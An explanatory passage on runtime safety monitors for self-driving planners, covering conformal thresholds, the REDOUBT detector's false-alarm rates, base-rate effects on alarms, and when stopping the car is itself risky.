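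The designers set the threshold using conformal prediction, which ranks a new case among known ones. Suppose they measure the spread of predictions in 999 familiar scenes and set the threshold at the 950th smallest value. The spread in a new scene of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so it exceeds the threshold 5% of the time.

This guarantee covers only false alarms. It does not limit how often the system misses an unfamiliar scene, because the calculation uses no unfamiliar scenes. Filos and colleagues instead choose their threshold to limit the number of missed warnings, which requires examples of the failures the system should catch.

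Contreras and colleagues report that their controller was safer and completed more journeys than two similar controllers without the fallback. They trained and calibrated the ensemble on data from real pedestrians but tested the driving in simulation.

The fallback can be very restrictive. If the assumed maximum speed is 3 metres per second, a pedestrian could be anywhere within 6 metres after two seconds and 12 metres after four. On a busy street, the areas pedestrians could reach may cover the whole road, leaving the car nowhere to go. A lower assumed speed would leave more room, but the guarantee would fail whenever someone ran faster.

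### The price of false alarms

*REDOUBT*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, combines two checks on a driving planner. The first estimates how likely the current scene is under the training data, and the second predicts whether the chosen plan will cause a collision or leave the road. The system treats a plan as safe only if it passes both. The first check can catch a high-confidence plan in a kind of scene missing from the training data, while the second can catch a left turn that would fail in dense traffic, even if the training data included such turns.

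REDOUBT caught 90.5% of "potentially unsafe" cases, compared with 55% and 66% for two simpler methods. But Wang and colleagues count every unfamiliar scene as potentially unsafe, even those where the car committed no violation. A monitor that always raised an alarm would score 100% on this measure.

Their other tests show the drawbacks of the checks. The table gives averages over four planners in simulations where other road users respond to the car.

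| What the check looks for | Threshold | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scenes | Accepts 95% of familiar scenes | Also accepts 61% of unfamiliar scenes |
| Collisions caused by the car | Catches 95% of them | Raises an alarm in 58% of cases without one |
| Leaving the road | Catches 95% of cases | Raises an alarm in 53% of cases without one |

These results were better than those of the methods Wang and colleagues used for comparison, but a car that raised an alarm on more than half of its safe plans would be unusable. A stricter threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more collisions.

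Even a much better detector would raise mostly false alarms if danger were rare. Suppose a car checks its plan every 4 seconds and one check in 10,000 comes before a crash, or about one every 11 hours of driving. A detector that catches 90% of crashes and raises false alarms in 5% of safe cases would interrupt the driver about 45 times an hour, and only one alarm in more than 500 would be real. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would interrupt about once an hour, and one alarm in 12 would be real. After hundreds of false alarms, a driver may ignore a real one.

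### When stopping is not safe

After an alarm, a car may have no better option than to stop, but stopping carries its own risks. Let $p$ be the probability of a crash if the car carries on, $s$ the probability of a crash if it stops, $C$ the cost of a crash and $D$ the cost of the delay. The car should stop only if

$$p\,C > s\,C + D$$

If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as the delay and stopping on a quiet street has a 0.01% chance of causing one, the car should stop when $p$ exceeds 0.11%. In a motorway lane, where the chance might be 2%, it should stop only when $p$ exceeds 2.1%. With a single alarm threshold for both roads, the car would stop too rarely on the street or too often on the motorway.

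Stopping is therefore another plan with uncertain consequences, and recordings of good drivers may contain hardly any examples of it. A planner that treats stopping as safe by definition is being optimistic. The risk also accumulates over repeated stops. If a false alarm halts the car in a motorway lane once an hour, the 2% risk per stop becomes an 18% chance of a crash over ten hours.

In some situations no default is safe. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a car that stops on a level crossing may be hit by a train. Withholding a drug while waiting for a doctor can harm the patient as much as the wrong dose. The planner then has to compare its bad options, because a rule that rejects every plan with a possible disaster would leave it with no plan to choose.

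A planner can sometimes prevent this by acting before it runs out of safe options. Cohen and colleagues list methods that take only actions that will probably let the planner return to its current state. The car can approach its first roundabout slowly for the same reason. With firm braking, it can stop in about 2 metres from 20 km/h and about 20 metres from 60 km/h, so at the lower speed it can examine the junction for longer and still stop before entering.
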